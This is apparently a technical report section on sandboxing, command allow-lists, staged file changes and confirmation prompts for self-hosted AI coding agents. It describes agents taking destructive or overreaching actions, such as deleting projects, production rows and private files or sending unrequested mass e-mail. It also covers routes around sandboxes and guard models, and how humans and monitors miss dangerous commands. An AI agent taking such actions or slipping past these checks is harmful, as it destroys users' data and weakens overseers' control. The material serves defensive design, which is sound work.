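Suppose Ana turns on a Docker sandbox for her shop project. Her agent also prepares reports from an order database on another server and sends a newsletter through a mail service. She therefore permits connections to those two hosts and puts both sets of credentials in the container. She mounts two folders:

| Folder on the host | Path in the container | Access |
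|---|---|---|
| `/home/ana/shop` | `/workspace` | Read-write |
| `/home/ana/suppliers` | `/reference` | Read-only |
| Everything else in `/home/ana` | Not mounted | None |

The agent then makes four mistakes:

| Accident | Cause | What the sandbox does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the home directory | The variable OUT points to `/home/ana` | Nothing exists at that path in the container | Ana loses nothing |
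| Deletes the project | The agent clears `/workspace` instead of `/workspace/build` | Allows it, because the mount is read-write | The project disappears from the host too |
| Deletes orders from the database | The settings name the live database instead of the test copy | Allows the connection, because the host is permitted | The orders are gone from the remote server |
| Sends a mass e-mail | The agent sends a test newsletter to the full customer list | Allows the connection, because the host is permitted | Thousands of customers receive it |

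The sandbox stops only the deletion of the home directory, and how much it protects depends on where the project is mounted. Docker Sandboxes normally mounts a project at the same path as on the host, so `/home/ana/shop` would exist inside the sandbox. Deleting `/home/ana` there would empty the project but leave Ana's photographs safe. Ana's container has no `/home/ana`, so `rm -rf` reports no error and the agent may not notice its mistake.

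The faulty settings file can still cause harm later because Ana shares its folder with the agent. If she runs the same clean-up command in her own terminal, outside the sandbox, it will delete her home directory. Docker recommends reviewing files that run during ordinary work, such as build scripts and Git hooks, before using them on the host. Docker intends this advice for untrusted agents, but it applies equally to accidental errors.

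Ana could turn the network off, but then the agent couldn't use the database or send the newsletter. Narrower credentials would be more useful. An earlier version of Docker's *Advanced configurations* tells users to put only test keys in a sandbox, "never production keys". A read-only database account would be enough for reports, and the mail service might offer a test key that delivers only to Ana's own address. Wang and colleagues give overly broad write access as one explanation for the Replit deletion.

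Sandlock can filter web requests by method as well as by host, so a deployer could let the agent read from a service without letting it post anything. But most databases don't use web requests, and filtering encrypted web traffic requires installing an extra certificate in the sandbox.

Messages can also bypass the sandbox. According to OpenClaw, agents with access to its message tool can by default send messages across conversations and chat services. These go through the gateway on the host, so turning off the container's network would presumably not stop them, and the deployer has to restrict the tool itself.

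### When the sandbox breaks the work

Sandboxes interfere with legitimate work because ordinary programs need files and connections that a deployer is unlikely to think to allow. A compiler writes temporary files outside the project, a package manager keeps a shared cache, and a test suite may start a server. Zhong and colleagues found reports of sandboxes that blocked tests, builds and GPU access.

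Many of these problems have simple fixes. Wang and Zheng ran unmodified versions of Python, make, Node and pytest in Sandlock after granting access to folders for temporary files. Installing packages from inside OpenClaw's sandbox requires a network connection, a writable system folder and the root user, so the deployer has to loosen several restrictions. The deployer can keep those restrictions in place by building an image with the necessary packages in advance.

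Codex's sandbox can fail to start on some Ubuntu machines because a security policy prevents ordinary users from creating the isolated environments it needs. The documentation shipped with OpenClaw 2026.6.9 lists the resulting errors.

Prasakis asked current and former sandbox users what they had found difficult. Of 33 people, 8 mentioned networking, 8 having to set everything up again inside the sandbox, and 7 sharing files with the host. Of the 26 current users, 9 reported no significant difficulties. Prasakis recruited respondents through professional and university contacts and describes the survey as informal, so the survey shows what kinds of trouble people have but not how common each is.

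### The offer to rerun a command outside

Codex and Cursor offer to rerun failed commands outside the sandbox partly because a harness can't give a running command access to a missing folder. Docker and Bubblewrap fix the list of accessible folders when the sandbox starts, and Landlock lets a running program add restrictions but never remove them. The harness therefore has to restart the command, and the simplest way is to run it without the sandbox.

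Rerunning a command outside the sandbox usually removes far more protection than necessary. Suppose Ana's `make test` fails because the tests need a network port. The prompt to rerun it outside the sandbox shows her only the command, not the steps it runs. If she agrees, every step runs with her full rights, including any clean-up step that uses the faulty variable.

In Zhong and colleagues' tests on 112 routine file tasks, Codex averaged 1.8 tool calls per task, compared with 1.0 for Claude Code, because it often ran a command in the sandbox and then again outside it. They report that repeated prompts to run commands outside the sandbox lead users to turn it off entirely.

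OpenClaw has an elevated mode that also runs commands outside the sandbox. A deployer can disable it with `tools.elevated.enabled: false`, which is part of OpenClaw's hardened configuration. If a command then fails because it needs a missing folder or a blocked connection, the deployer has to mount the folder or permit the connection and recreate the sandbox before retrying. This takes longer than running the command outside the sandbox, but it keeps the rest of the machine protected.

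### Settings without a sandbox

An OpenClaw configuration can contain strict sandbox settings that have no effect because `sandbox.mode` is still off. The security audit reports this as `sandbox.docker_config_mode_off`, but only as a warning, and OpenClaw's automatic repair doesn't fix it.

The mode `non-main` sandboxes group chats and other secondary sessions but leaves the owner's main session on the host. OpenClaw's documentation uses this mode in its minimal example for enabling sandboxing. Someone who copies the example would be protected when other people write to the agent in a group, but not when they make requests in their own main session, such as Ana's clean-up. Sandboxing every session requires the mode `all`.

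OpenHands' *Overview* lists a "process sandbox" among its options and labels it "unsafe, but fast". This option runs the agent as a regular process with access to all the user's files, so it isn't a sandbox in the sense used here. A deployer can select it with `RUNTIME=process` or the older value `local`.

### Holding changes until the user accepts them

An ordinary sandbox has to allow or refuse each change as it happens. YoloFS, a Linux file system built by Zhong and colleagues, instead lets the agent make changes but keeps them separate from the real files until the user has seen them.

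The first is staging. When the agent edits a file, YoloFS saves the new version in a separate store and leaves the original alone. It records deletions without carrying them out. The agent's later commands run as if the changes had gone through. At the end, the user runs `yolo review` to see what changed, then `yolo commit` to apply the changes or `yolo abort` to discard them. The agent can't commit its own changes.

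Snapshots let the agent correct its own mistakes. After each command, YoloFS saves the current state and gives the agent a list of the files that the command created, changed or deleted. If the list looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try another approach. YoloFS also keeps the abandoned states, so the agent can restore one if it should not have undone it.

The third part is a set of access rules that the user can add to while the agent works. Each rule covers a file, or a folder and everything inside it. A rule can allow access, allow only reading, deny access, or require the user's approval, either for every access or only for writing. When a command needs approval, YoloFS pauses it and shows the user the path and the operation. The user can answer for that one request or save the answer as a rule. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS denies access.

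In Ana's case, this would be considerably better than a normal confirmation prompt. YoloFS prompts the user by default before a command accesses the home directory, so Ana would see that a command meant to clear a build folder was about to access her photographs. Even if she allowed it, the photographs would remain on disk until she committed the deletion.

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS with Claude Code on 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly caused damage. For example, one command was supposed to check code for errors but also deleted source files. They did not specifically tell the agent to look for damage. They also ran the 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying or deleting a file, and counted how often the user had to respond.

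| Set-up | 11 tasks with hidden damage | Success on 112 routine tasks | User responses per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | Agent undid the damage in 8; YoloFS held it for review in 3 | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | Damage in 10; asked the user in 1 | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | Asked the user in 11 | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot CLI | Damage in 10; asked the user in 1 | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | Damage in 9; failed to run the command in 2 | 75% | 2.2 |

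YoloFS roughly halved the number of responses that Claude Code needed, without reducing its success rate. Codex needed equally few, but its prompts were requests to run a command outside the sandbox and didn't show what the command would do to files, so Zhong and colleagues didn't count its 11 questions as successes.

In the three tasks where the agent accepted the damage, the damage looked like part of the job. One script copied the source code to a deployment folder and then deleted the original, which the agent took to be normal. In such cases YoloFS protects the files only if the user reads the review and notices the problem. The experiment didn't test whether users would do so, because a program answered the prompts and always allowed access. A user who has stopped reading confirmation prompts might also commit a long list of changes without reading it.

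The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so an unexpected deletion was easy to spot. A large build can change thousands of files, and a smaller self-hosted model may be worse at noticing the one that matters. Many self-hosted agents would therefore probably do worse than 8 out of 11. Staging doesn't depend on the quality of the model, so it is the more reliable part of the design.

YoloFS is open source and runs on the standard kernels of Ubuntu 24.04 and 26.04. It added almost no delay to reading and writing files. Its developers have connected it to Claude Code, Copilot and Gemini CLI, but deployers of OpenClaw or OpenHands would have to connect it themselves.

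Sandlock and OpenHands offer simpler versions of this idea. Sandlock can collect a command's file changes and then apply or discard them, and its dry-run option shows the changes without applying them. OpenHands can place a writable layer over a mounted folder, so the original stays unchanged.

These tools can hold back changes to files, but they can't recall anything that has left the machine. Ana's newsletter would reach her customers before she opened the review, and the orders would already be missing from the remote database. Leaked secrets can't be recalled either, so YoloFS asks before the agent reads a sensitive file. A self-hosted model helps a little, since the file's contents don't go to a provider with the next prompt, but the agent could still include a password in a message or in code it publishes.

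Wang and Zheng suggest holding outgoing web requests until the user accepts the rest of the agent's work, but Sandlock doesn't do this yet. Holding requests could work for sending a newsletter, but not when the agent needs the answer before it can continue, as with most database queries.

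## Writing rules for which commands may run

Ana's agent could still delete her project because the project was inside the sandbox. A command rule can block a delete command before it runs, but the rule can check little more than the command's text. Rules therefore work best when an agent routinely repeats a few dozen commands whose effects are clear from their text.

### Refuse, run or ask

A harness with command rules usually makes a three-way decision about each command:

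1. If a deny rule matches, the harness refuses the command.
2. If no deny rule matches but an allow rule does, the harness runs it.
3. If neither matches, the harness asks.

*One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) describes this as the common arrangement in agents that run in a terminal. The question normally goes to the user, though some harnesses now send it to a guard model.

The harness checks deny rules before allow rules, so it refuses a command that matches both. Suppose Ana allows every `git` command but denies `git push`. The harness runs `git status` but refuses `git push origin main`. If it checked allow rules first, the push would run because Ana allows every `git` command. `npm install` matches neither rule, so the harness prompts Ana for approval.

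Many harnesses also have modes that change what happens when no rule matches. Docker documents four for its own agent program. `strict` prompts the user about every call. `balanced` runs calls that the program classes as safe and prompts about the rest. `restricted`, meant for unattended runs, also runs the safe calls but blocks the rest without prompting. `autonomous` runs every call without prompting unless a deny rule blocks it. Claude Code's bypass mode also turns off prompts but keeps deny rules in force, according to Anthropic's documentation.

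### How a rule matches a command

The simplest method, which Codex uses, compares the start of the command with a prefix, so a rule for `git log` also covers `git log --oneline`. OpenCode uses wildcards, where `*` stands for any text, so `npm run *` covers both `npm run build` and `npm run deploy`. A regular expression is a more exact pattern that can fix a command's arguments completely or permit only certain variants.

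OpenClaw uses wildcards for the program and, optionally, a regular expression for its arguments. This policy is adapted from the samples in OpenClaw's documentation:

```json
{
  "version": 1,
  "defaults": {
    "security": "allowlist",
    "ask": "on-miss",
    "askFallback": "deny"
  },
  "agents": {
    "main": {
      "allowlist": [
        { "pattern": "/opt/homebrew/bin/rg" },
        { "pattern": "python3", "argPattern": "^safe\\.py$" }
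      ]
    }
  }
}
```

The first entry permits the search program `rg` at one location, with any arguments. The second permits `python3 safe.py` and no other use of Python. `^` and `$` mark the start and end of the arguments, and without them the rule would also match longer arguments that contain `safe.py`. If the list had another entry for `python3` with no `argPattern`, the restriction would have no effect, because OpenClaw would fall back to that entry.

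When a command joins several others, every part has to match a rule. Adding `rm` to the list would not be enough for Ana's `. ./settings.sh; rm -rf "$OUT"` to run unprompted under this policy. A rule would also have to cover `. ./settings.sh`, which loads the settings.

### OpenClaw's two settings

The policy above sets the two values that control host commands in OpenClaw. `security` determines which commands are eligible to run: none (`deny`), those on the allow-list (`allowlist`) or all (`full`). `ask` determines when OpenClaw prompts a person: never (`off`), only when a command is not on the allow-list (`on-miss`) or every time (`always`).

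| `security` | `ask` | Listed command | Unlisted command |
|---|---|---|---|
| `deny` | Any value | Refused | Refused |
| `allowlist` | `off` | Runs | Refused without a prompt |
| `allowlist` | `on-miss` | Runs | Prompt |
| `allowlist` | `always` | Prompt | Prompt |
| `full` | `off` (the default) | Runs | Runs |
| `full` | `on-miss` | Runs | Runs, at least in older versions |
| `full` | `always` | Prompt | Prompt |

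OpenClaw's *Permission modes* explains the most common pairs of `security` and `ask` settings. Changing only `ask` to `on-miss` leaves `security` at its default, `full`, and may not produce prompts for unlisted commands. In an older version of OpenClaw's source code, `on-miss` leads to a prompt only when `security` is `allowlist`. The current documentation doesn't settle what `on-miss` does with `full`, so it is safer to change both settings.

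A third setting, `askFallback`, applies when a command needs a prompt and nobody can answer it. The default is to refuse.

In current versions of OpenClaw, the preferred way to configure this is a single setting, `tools.exec.mode`. Its values `deny`, `allowlist` and `full` correspond to the `security` values with prompts off. `ask` uses an allow-list and prompts for everything else, and `auto` sends eligible unlisted commands to the guard model first. No mode exactly matches the older pairs that include `always`, so a deployer who wants a prompt for every command has to keep the two older fields.

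### One command, two effects

A rule can match a command exactly and still permit the wrong action, because the same command can do different things in different workspaces. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to remove the build files and compile the project again. The agent proposes `make clean && make`. The build tool `make` reads the instructions for `clean` from a file called the Makefile. In one workspace those instructions delete only the `build` folder, but in another they delete the source code and the project's Git history.

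A rule that allows or denies `make clean` would do so in both workspaces. Wu and colleagues built test tasks on the same principle, pairing each dangerous task with one that has the same request and command but a harmless tool behind it. They found that checkers relying on text tend to block both tasks in a pair or neither. Their own system takes a snapshot of the agent's container, runs the command there and decides whether to block it based on what changed. If it blocks the command, it restores the snapshot.

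Even when the text names the files, pattern matching can't determine whether the user still needs them. Wang and colleagues give the example of deleting all `.tmp` files in a project folder. Whether that is safe depends on how the project's owner works.

As a partial remedy, OpenClaw tries to identify the script file when a person approves a command that runs a script, and it blocks the command if that file changes before execution. This would not have helped Ana, because her settings file had already been wrong for an hour when the agent proposed the deletion.

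### Why allowing an interpreter allows everything

Python, Node and the shell are interpreters, which run whatever code they are given. A rule that permits `python3` with any arguments therefore permits anything a Python program can do, including deleting files and starting programs that are not on the list. Build tools, test runners and package managers are similar because they run code from the project.

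For this reason, Claude Code's automatic mode sends interpreters, shells and package-manager scripts to its guard model even if the user's allow-list would have let them through, according to Chen and Lin. OpenClaw has a comparable setting, `tools.exec.strictInlineEval`, which is off by default. It requires approval when code is part of the command itself, as in `python -c`. OpenClaw's security audit warns if an allow-list includes interpreters while this setting is off.

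A rule that fixes the arguments, like the `safe.py` rule, is much narrower, but it identifies the script only by name. If the agent can edit `safe.py`, a mistaken edit will run without a prompt. Mounting the script read-only prevents this.

OpenClaw has a list of "safe bins", small text tools that may run in allow-list mode without an entry of their own. The current defaults are `cut`, `uniq`, `head`, `tail`, `tr` and `wc`. An older version also included `grep`, `sort` and `jq`. Safe bins may only process text that another command passes to them, and OpenClaw rejects any use that names a file. OpenClaw's advanced guide tells deployers not to add interpreters to the list.

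### Commands the author never thought of

Allow-lists and deny-lists differ most in how they treat a command their author did not foresee. If prompts are off, a deny-list lets the command run and an allow-list refuses it. If prompts are on, both leave the decision to the user, so a deny-list prevents an unforeseen accident only if the user notices that the command is harmful.

A deny-list causes few interruptions but can miss most dangerous commands. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a list of 22 patterns for destructive commands and data theft. The list blocked none of 329 safe commands, but it caught only 17% of 220 dangerous ones. The lists that people write for their own projects also have gaps. Chen and Lin found that 69.0 to 98.6% of 1,709 deny-lists on GitHub did not fully cover the file operations they were meant to block.

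Both results probably understate how well deny-lists prevent accidents. Most of the dangerous commands in the first test came from collections of attack techniques, and Chen and Lin assume an attacker who knows the list. A model that makes a mistake will usually use the ordinary deletion command, which deny-list authors remember to include. False blocks are the more serious problem when the aim is to prevent accidents, because normal work uses the same command.

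An allow-list has the opposite problem. At first, nearly every command leads to a prompt or a refusal, and later each new tool or option does too. Interruptions become rarer as the list grows, but careless additions weaken the protection. Wang and colleagues point out that each click on "always allow" widens what an agent may do, and that products have no systematic way to narrow it again.

An allow-list is the better foundation for preventing accidents, because its gaps cause interruptions rather than lost files. A few deny rules are still worth adding for actions the deployer never wants, such as a forced push to a shared repository. OpenClaw's documented command policy has no field for such rules. OpenClaw does have a setting called `gateway.nodes.denyCommands`, but it matches only the names of OpenClaw's own operations, such as `system.run`, and not shell text. Shell patterns entered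 there give no protection, and the security audit reports this.

### Rules that also check paths

CARE, the system that Liu and colleagues developed, is a more elaborate rule checker for shell commands. It doesn't stop at comparing text with patterns:

1. It rewrites the command in a standard form, for example by removing unnecessary quoting, without running any of it.
2. It parses the command into its parts and looks for risky structures, such as one command handing its output to another for execution.
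3. It classes the command by its program and options, from harmless reading to destruction, and gives it a risk score.
4. It extracts the file paths, expands `~` and follows links to find the real locations. It then scores each path by how sensitive it is and whether the command would read or write there. Reading a system file scores low and writing to it scores high. Files that hold secrets score high either way.
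5. It compares the command with 139 patterns for known risks.

CARE then combines the four scores, each between 0 and 1, as a weighted average:

`risk = w₁ × class + w₂ × path + w₃ × pattern + w₄ × structure`

The weights add up to one. CARE lets a command run if its score is below a lower threshold and refuses it if the score is above an upper threshold. For scores in between, CARE refuses the command if one piece of evidence is strong enough by itself, such as a write to a protected path. It sends the remaining cases to a language model, which Liu and colleagues ran on their own server. Only 23 of 549 test commands reached the model, so most decisions took well under a millisecond.

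The fixed rules caught 76% of the dangerous commands in the test, but only 53% without the path check. The path check seems the most promising part of the design for preventing accidents, since so many of them involve an ordinary command and a wrong path.

CARE still depends on being able to work out the path in advance. It receives the command, the locations of the workspace and home directory, and some information about links, but not the user's request or the earlier conversation. In Ana's case the path comes from a settings file that CARE doesn't run, so it could at most flag `rm -rf` in general. It has the same difficulty with `make clean`. Wu and colleagues class CARE as a checker that judges text.

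### Rules tied to where a command comes from

Liu and colleagues use "provenance" to mean the public catalogue a pattern comes from, not who or what issued the command. The catalogue affects how much weight the pattern gets.

The rules that OpenClaw writes itself do take a command's origin into account. Each agent has its own allow-list, so a permission for one doesn't extend to another. When a user chooses "Always allow here", OpenClaw saves the command's exact arguments and the folder, and it asks again before running the same command in a different folder. That would matter for `make clean`, because another folder may have a different Makefile.

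Permissions for scheduled jobs are even narrower. Each covers one agent, one job and one exact command, along with its folder and environment variables. If the user changes what the job does, the permission lapses, and undoing the change doesn't restore it. By default, permissions last until someone revokes them. The deployer can give new ones an expiry date, which partly addresses the complaint that permissions only ever widen.

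### Building a narrow allow-list from a log

A deployer can't easily guess which commands an agent will need, but can find them in a record of the agent's ordinary work. The steps below use OpenClaw's settings, but the same approach works with any harness that has an allow-list.

1. **Turn on prompts for unlisted commands.** In OpenClaw, this means setting `tools.exec.mode` to `ask`, restarting the gateway and checking the result with `openclaw approvals get`.
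2. **Work normally for a week or two.** Choose "allow once" each time, so that the list stays empty while the log fills. OpenClaw keeps session transcripts on disk, which can serve as the log.
3. **Count the commands.** Group them by program and arguments, and set aside anything that occurred only once or twice. A rare command can go on asking.
4. **Find out what determines each command's effect.** A command is a good candidate if its text answers that question. If the answer lies in a script, a variable or a build file, it is a poor one.
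5. **Write the narrowest rule that covers the recorded uses.** If the arguments never vary, "Always allow here" writes the rule. If they do, use an `argPattern` with both `^` and `$`.

Ana's log might lead to these decisions:

| Command | What determines its effect | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| `git status` | The text | Allow, with the arguments `^status$` |
| `rm -rf /home/ana/shop/build` | The path in the text | Allow, with the arguments `^-rf /home/ana/shop/build$` |
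| `. ./settings.sh; rm -rf "$OUT"` | The settings file | Keep asking |
| `make clean` | The Makefile | Keep asking, or run it only in a sandbox |
| `python3 report.py` | The script | Allow if the agent can't edit the script |
| `git push` | The text, but the result leaves the machine | Keep asking |

The two deletions have the same effect when the variable is set correctly. Ana can use AGENTS.md to ask the agent to write the path out in full. If it complies, the clean-up runs without a prompt and can delete only the build folder. If it uses the variable anyway, she gets a prompt, and she can see from the variable that she should check the settings file.

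6. **Test the list.** Try a listed command, then the same program with different arguments, then a listed command joined to an unlisted one. Only the first should run without a prompt. Harmless commands are enough for this.
7. **Decide what happens when nobody is there.** For unattended work, change the mode to `allowlist`, so that OpenClaw refuses unlisted commands straight away.
8. **Remove what the agent no longer uses.** OpenClaw's control panel shows when each rule last matched a command. A rule that has matched nothing for a month or two can go, since the worst result is one more prompt.

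## Choosing which steps a person must confirm

Even with her allow-list, Ana still gets a prompt for `make clean`, for `git push` and for anything new. If she answers dozens of these a day, she will probably read few of them carefully. It would be better to ask her only about steps that nobody could reverse, and to rely on the sandbox, backups and Git for the rest.

### A test for irreversible steps

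*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for undoing an action completely. A full record of the earlier state must exist, the agent or its user must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider must have seen or acted on the change. If a condition fails, a further action may still make up for the loss, as a refund does for a mistaken payment. In this report, a step is irreversible if it fails at least one condition and nothing would make up for the loss at a cost the deployer accepts.

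Four questions sort most steps:

1. What would restore the earlier state? A backup or commit counts only if it predates the step and contains the affected files.
2. Who can restore it? An agent can't repair its own mistake if the repair needs a colleague, a bank or a database administrator.
3. What would it cost in time, money and other people's work?
4. Does the effect leave the machine? Deleting a sent message doesn't make its readers forget it.

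Undoing a mistake tends to get harder the longer it goes unnoticed, because others may have edited the same file since. Waghmare and Sufi had a program edit a file, then added a later edit by someone else. Restoring the saved copy erased the later edit every time. Merging the versions preserved it when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but a person had to decide what to keep when both edits changed the same line.

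For ten things Ana's agent might do, the answers look like this:

| Action | What restores the earlier state | Who can do it | Cost | Leaves the machine? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the customer list | Nothing has changed | Nobody needs to | None | No | Run |
| Edit a source file that has no uncommitted changes | The last Git commit | Agent or Ana | Seconds | No | Run |
| Make a Git commit | A soft reset | Agent or Ana | Seconds | No | Run |
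| Delete the build folder | Compiling again | Agent or Ana | Minutes | No | Run |
| Delete a file that Git ignores | A backup, if there is one | Ana | Possibly the whole file | No | Confirm, or copy it first |
| Close a browser tab with an unsaved draft | Sometimes, reopening the tab | Agent or Ana | Possibly the draft | No | Confirm |
| Change rows in the live order database | A backup | The database administrator | Hours, and perhaps newer orders | Yes | Confirm |
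| Force-push to a shared repository | A colleague's copy of the old commits | The colleague | Minutes to days | Yes | Confirm |
| Pay a supplier | A refund | The supplier | Days, perhaps a fee | Yes | Confirm, or set a budget in advance |
| Send the newsletter | Nothing | Nobody | The customers have read it | Yes | Confirm |

Reading the customer list stays on the machine only because Ana hosts the model herself.

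Some of these answers have exceptions. Waghmare and Sufi found that a soft reset during an unfinished merge restored the files but lost Git's record of the merge. If a colleague had committed after the agent, the usual undo command removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. Reopening a closed tab recovered text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. None of the three recovered an unsaved draft from a rich-text editor.

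Sorting steps also takes judgement. When Sufi reviewed 148 tools using AI suggestions, the ratings matched the project's own draft in 75 cases and were stricter in 67. The differences came partly from assumptions about who might have seen a change and who could reverse it. A deployer who isn't sure should treat the step as irreversible, as Waghmare and Sufi's software does with any tool call it doesn't recognise.

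Reversibility is also separate from severity. An agent doesn't need to ask for confirmation before deleting a temporary file that no one needs, even though the deletion can't be undone.

A deployer can let some steps run without confirmation by making them reversible. *Parallax* (2026) proposes that the harness save a copy of the affected files or data before every destructive action, and that it require a person's confirmation for irreversible actions that reach outside systems, such as sending an e-mail. The harness has to check that the copy exists before it runs the destructive action. In Waghmare and Sufi's design, if the copy fails, the action returns to its original, stricter class.

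### How a harness pauses

A confirmation prompt has to stop the agent, keep its place, show a person something and act on the answer. LangGraph, OpenHands and OpenClaw do this differently:

| | LangGraph | OpenHands | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| What causes the pause | The developer's call to `interrupt()` | A policy: confirm every action, none, or only risky ones | The command settings, for example `ask` mode and an unlisted command |
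| What the software saves | The agent's state | The proposed action and its risk rating | The exact command, folder and session |
| What the person sees | Whatever the developer passes to `interrupt()` | What the developer's program displays | The command, folder, agent and host machine |
| Possible answers | Any value, such as yes, no or an edited action | Approve, or reject with feedback | Allow once, always allow here (if the policy permits it), or deny |
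| If nobody answers | Waits indefinitely | The developer's program has to decide | Refuses, unless the deployer has changed the fallback |

In LangGraph, the developer first sets up a checkpointer, which stores the agent's state under an identifier called a thread ID. When the code reaches `interrupt()`, LangGraph saves that state and passes the information meant for the person to the surrounding program. The program later resumes the same thread with the person's answer. The checkpoint can't restore Ana's files because it doesn't contain them.

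After the person answers, LangGraph restarts the whole step, known as a node, rather than continuing from the line where it stopped, so any code before the pause runs again. If that code pays a supplier, it may pay them twice. LangChain therefore advises developers to put actions with lasting effects after the pause. It also warns against placing `interrupt()` inside general error-handling code, which can catch the signal meant to stop the run.

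OpenHands' usual policy, `ConfirmRisky`, requires confirmation only for actions rated high or unknown risk. OpenHands describes this policy as the default, but developers are instructed in its guide to configure both the policy and the component that rates risk, so setting both explicitly is safer. In the standard set-up, the agent's own model writes the rating as part of the tool call, which requires no extra model call but is a weak check on honest mistakes. If the model misidentifies OUT as the build folder, it will probably rate the deletion as low risk for the same reason. OpenHands also offers pattern checks that run locally without a model.

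When a deployer turns on OpenClaw's prompts, "allow once" approves only the command shown in the prompt. If the agent's request changes after the prompt appears, OpenClaw either runs the original version or refuses. In the macOS app, the user has to press Command-Return to approve, not just Return, which makes it a little harder to approve by reflex.

### When nobody is there to answer

An unattended run needs a rule for confirmation prompts that nobody answers, and the safest is to refuse the action. Waiting also protects the files, but the situation may have changed by the time someone answers. LangChain advises rereading outside information, such as prices or stock, before acting on an approval that comes after a long pause.

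OpenClaw treats scheduled jobs as a special case. When a job on the gateway machine needs approval for a command, it waits for an answer if OpenClaw's control panel or one of its apps is connected. Otherwise, OpenClaw refuses the command at once and returns an error message with instructions for changing the policy. It never sends these approval requests to chat services, so someone who usually approves commands in Telegram will not see a nightly job's requests there.

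A harness can respond to a refusal by letting the agent continue or by ending the run. OpenClaw lets deployers choose between these for outside coding agents it runs through its ACPX plugin. The `deny` setting refuses the action and continues where possible, while `fail` aborts the run. Continuing makes sense if the agent can finish the task safely without the refused step. For irreversible steps, the simplest solution is often to split the job. Ana's agent can write the newsletter overnight and save it as a draft for her to send in the morning.

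### An experiment with 1,053 testers

A prompt helps only if the person rejects the dangerous action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that measured how often people do so. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, but the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

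Anthropic also gave the same commands to the guard model in Claude Code's auto mode, which reviews actions in place of the user. The company reports the totals and the cases where the two disagreed, and the remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Guard model blocked | Guard model allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
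| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 (11%) | 1,053 |

If Claude Code had required both the guard model and a person to approve every command, it would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the guard model stopped alone.

People also did worse as sessions went on. They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the guard model's rate stayed the same. This is good evidence of approval fatigue, but fatigue can't be the main explanation for the low overall rate, because people approved most of the dangerous commands even early on.

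The artificial setting may partly explain this. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose, and they may have assumed that the test environment was safe. Ana would probably check a command more carefully if it could delete her photographs. But the testers also knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful than usual.

Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, and it published the results in the announcement that made auto mode the default on several plans. In its report of the experiment, Anthropic does not give the rate of false blocks, and a high catch rate is hard to judge without it. Willison (2026), commenting on the announcement in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that auto mode is better than constant approval but points out that it would still have missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

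For self-hosters, the figure for people is more useful than the figure for the guard model. Many harnesses ask people to approve command text, so they are likely to have the same weakness. The 89% figure is for a guard model inside a proprietary harness. Self-hosters can run a guard model locally, as the next section describes, but can't assume it would do as well.

People did much better in an independent study of a different setting. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant for a day of e-mail, travel and errands. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet. People who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions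 and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required.

Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. There were only 18 prompts, and more than a third concerned an unwanted action, so participants had good reason to stay alert. Some may have approved an extra action because they liked the idea. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which factor mattered most, but they suggest that 13.6% is not a fixed limit on human attention.

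In another of Yan's groups, a guard model reviewed the actions first. It correctly referred all seven unwanted actions to the participants, but they blocked only 53.9% of them, so referring doubtful actions to a person did not reliably stop the unwanted ones.

### Approval rates in real use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave the figure as 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most prompts are for harmless commands. If one prompt in a hundred were for something harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%.

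Users evidently read plans and respond to them, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents for a whole task. Some of those rejections surely concern taste or design rather than safety, and a plan leaves more to disagree with than a single command does.

Experience seems to change how people supervise agents. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users more often turned on automatic approval, but also more often interrupted the agent. Watching and interrupting can work for a long refactoring job, but it is too late to interrupt once the agent has sent the newsletter. Many users switch prompts off altogether, which a later section covers.

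Anthropic also looked for actual harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as severe if it scored at least 7 out of 10, where 7 was the level of deleting rows from a production database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained severe harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was also higher for manual sessions at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

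These percentages apply only to flagged sessions, so the rates across all sessions are presumably much lower. Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier, which could explain some of the difference. The comparison is evidence against the idea that manual approval is clearly safer, but it can't show that changing modes would cut anyone's risk by more than half.

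### What only the user knows

Wang and colleagues argue that people must stay involved because only they can supply the intent that determines whether an action is right. A guard model compares the action with the user's request, but requests such as "fix this bug" leave most boundaries unstated. Some of the missing information is known only to the user, so a better model can't recover it. A person can also state a boundary directly instead of leaving a model to infer it. They add that an attacker who can manipulate the agent may be able to manipulate the guard model too, and that the industry has kept people involved.

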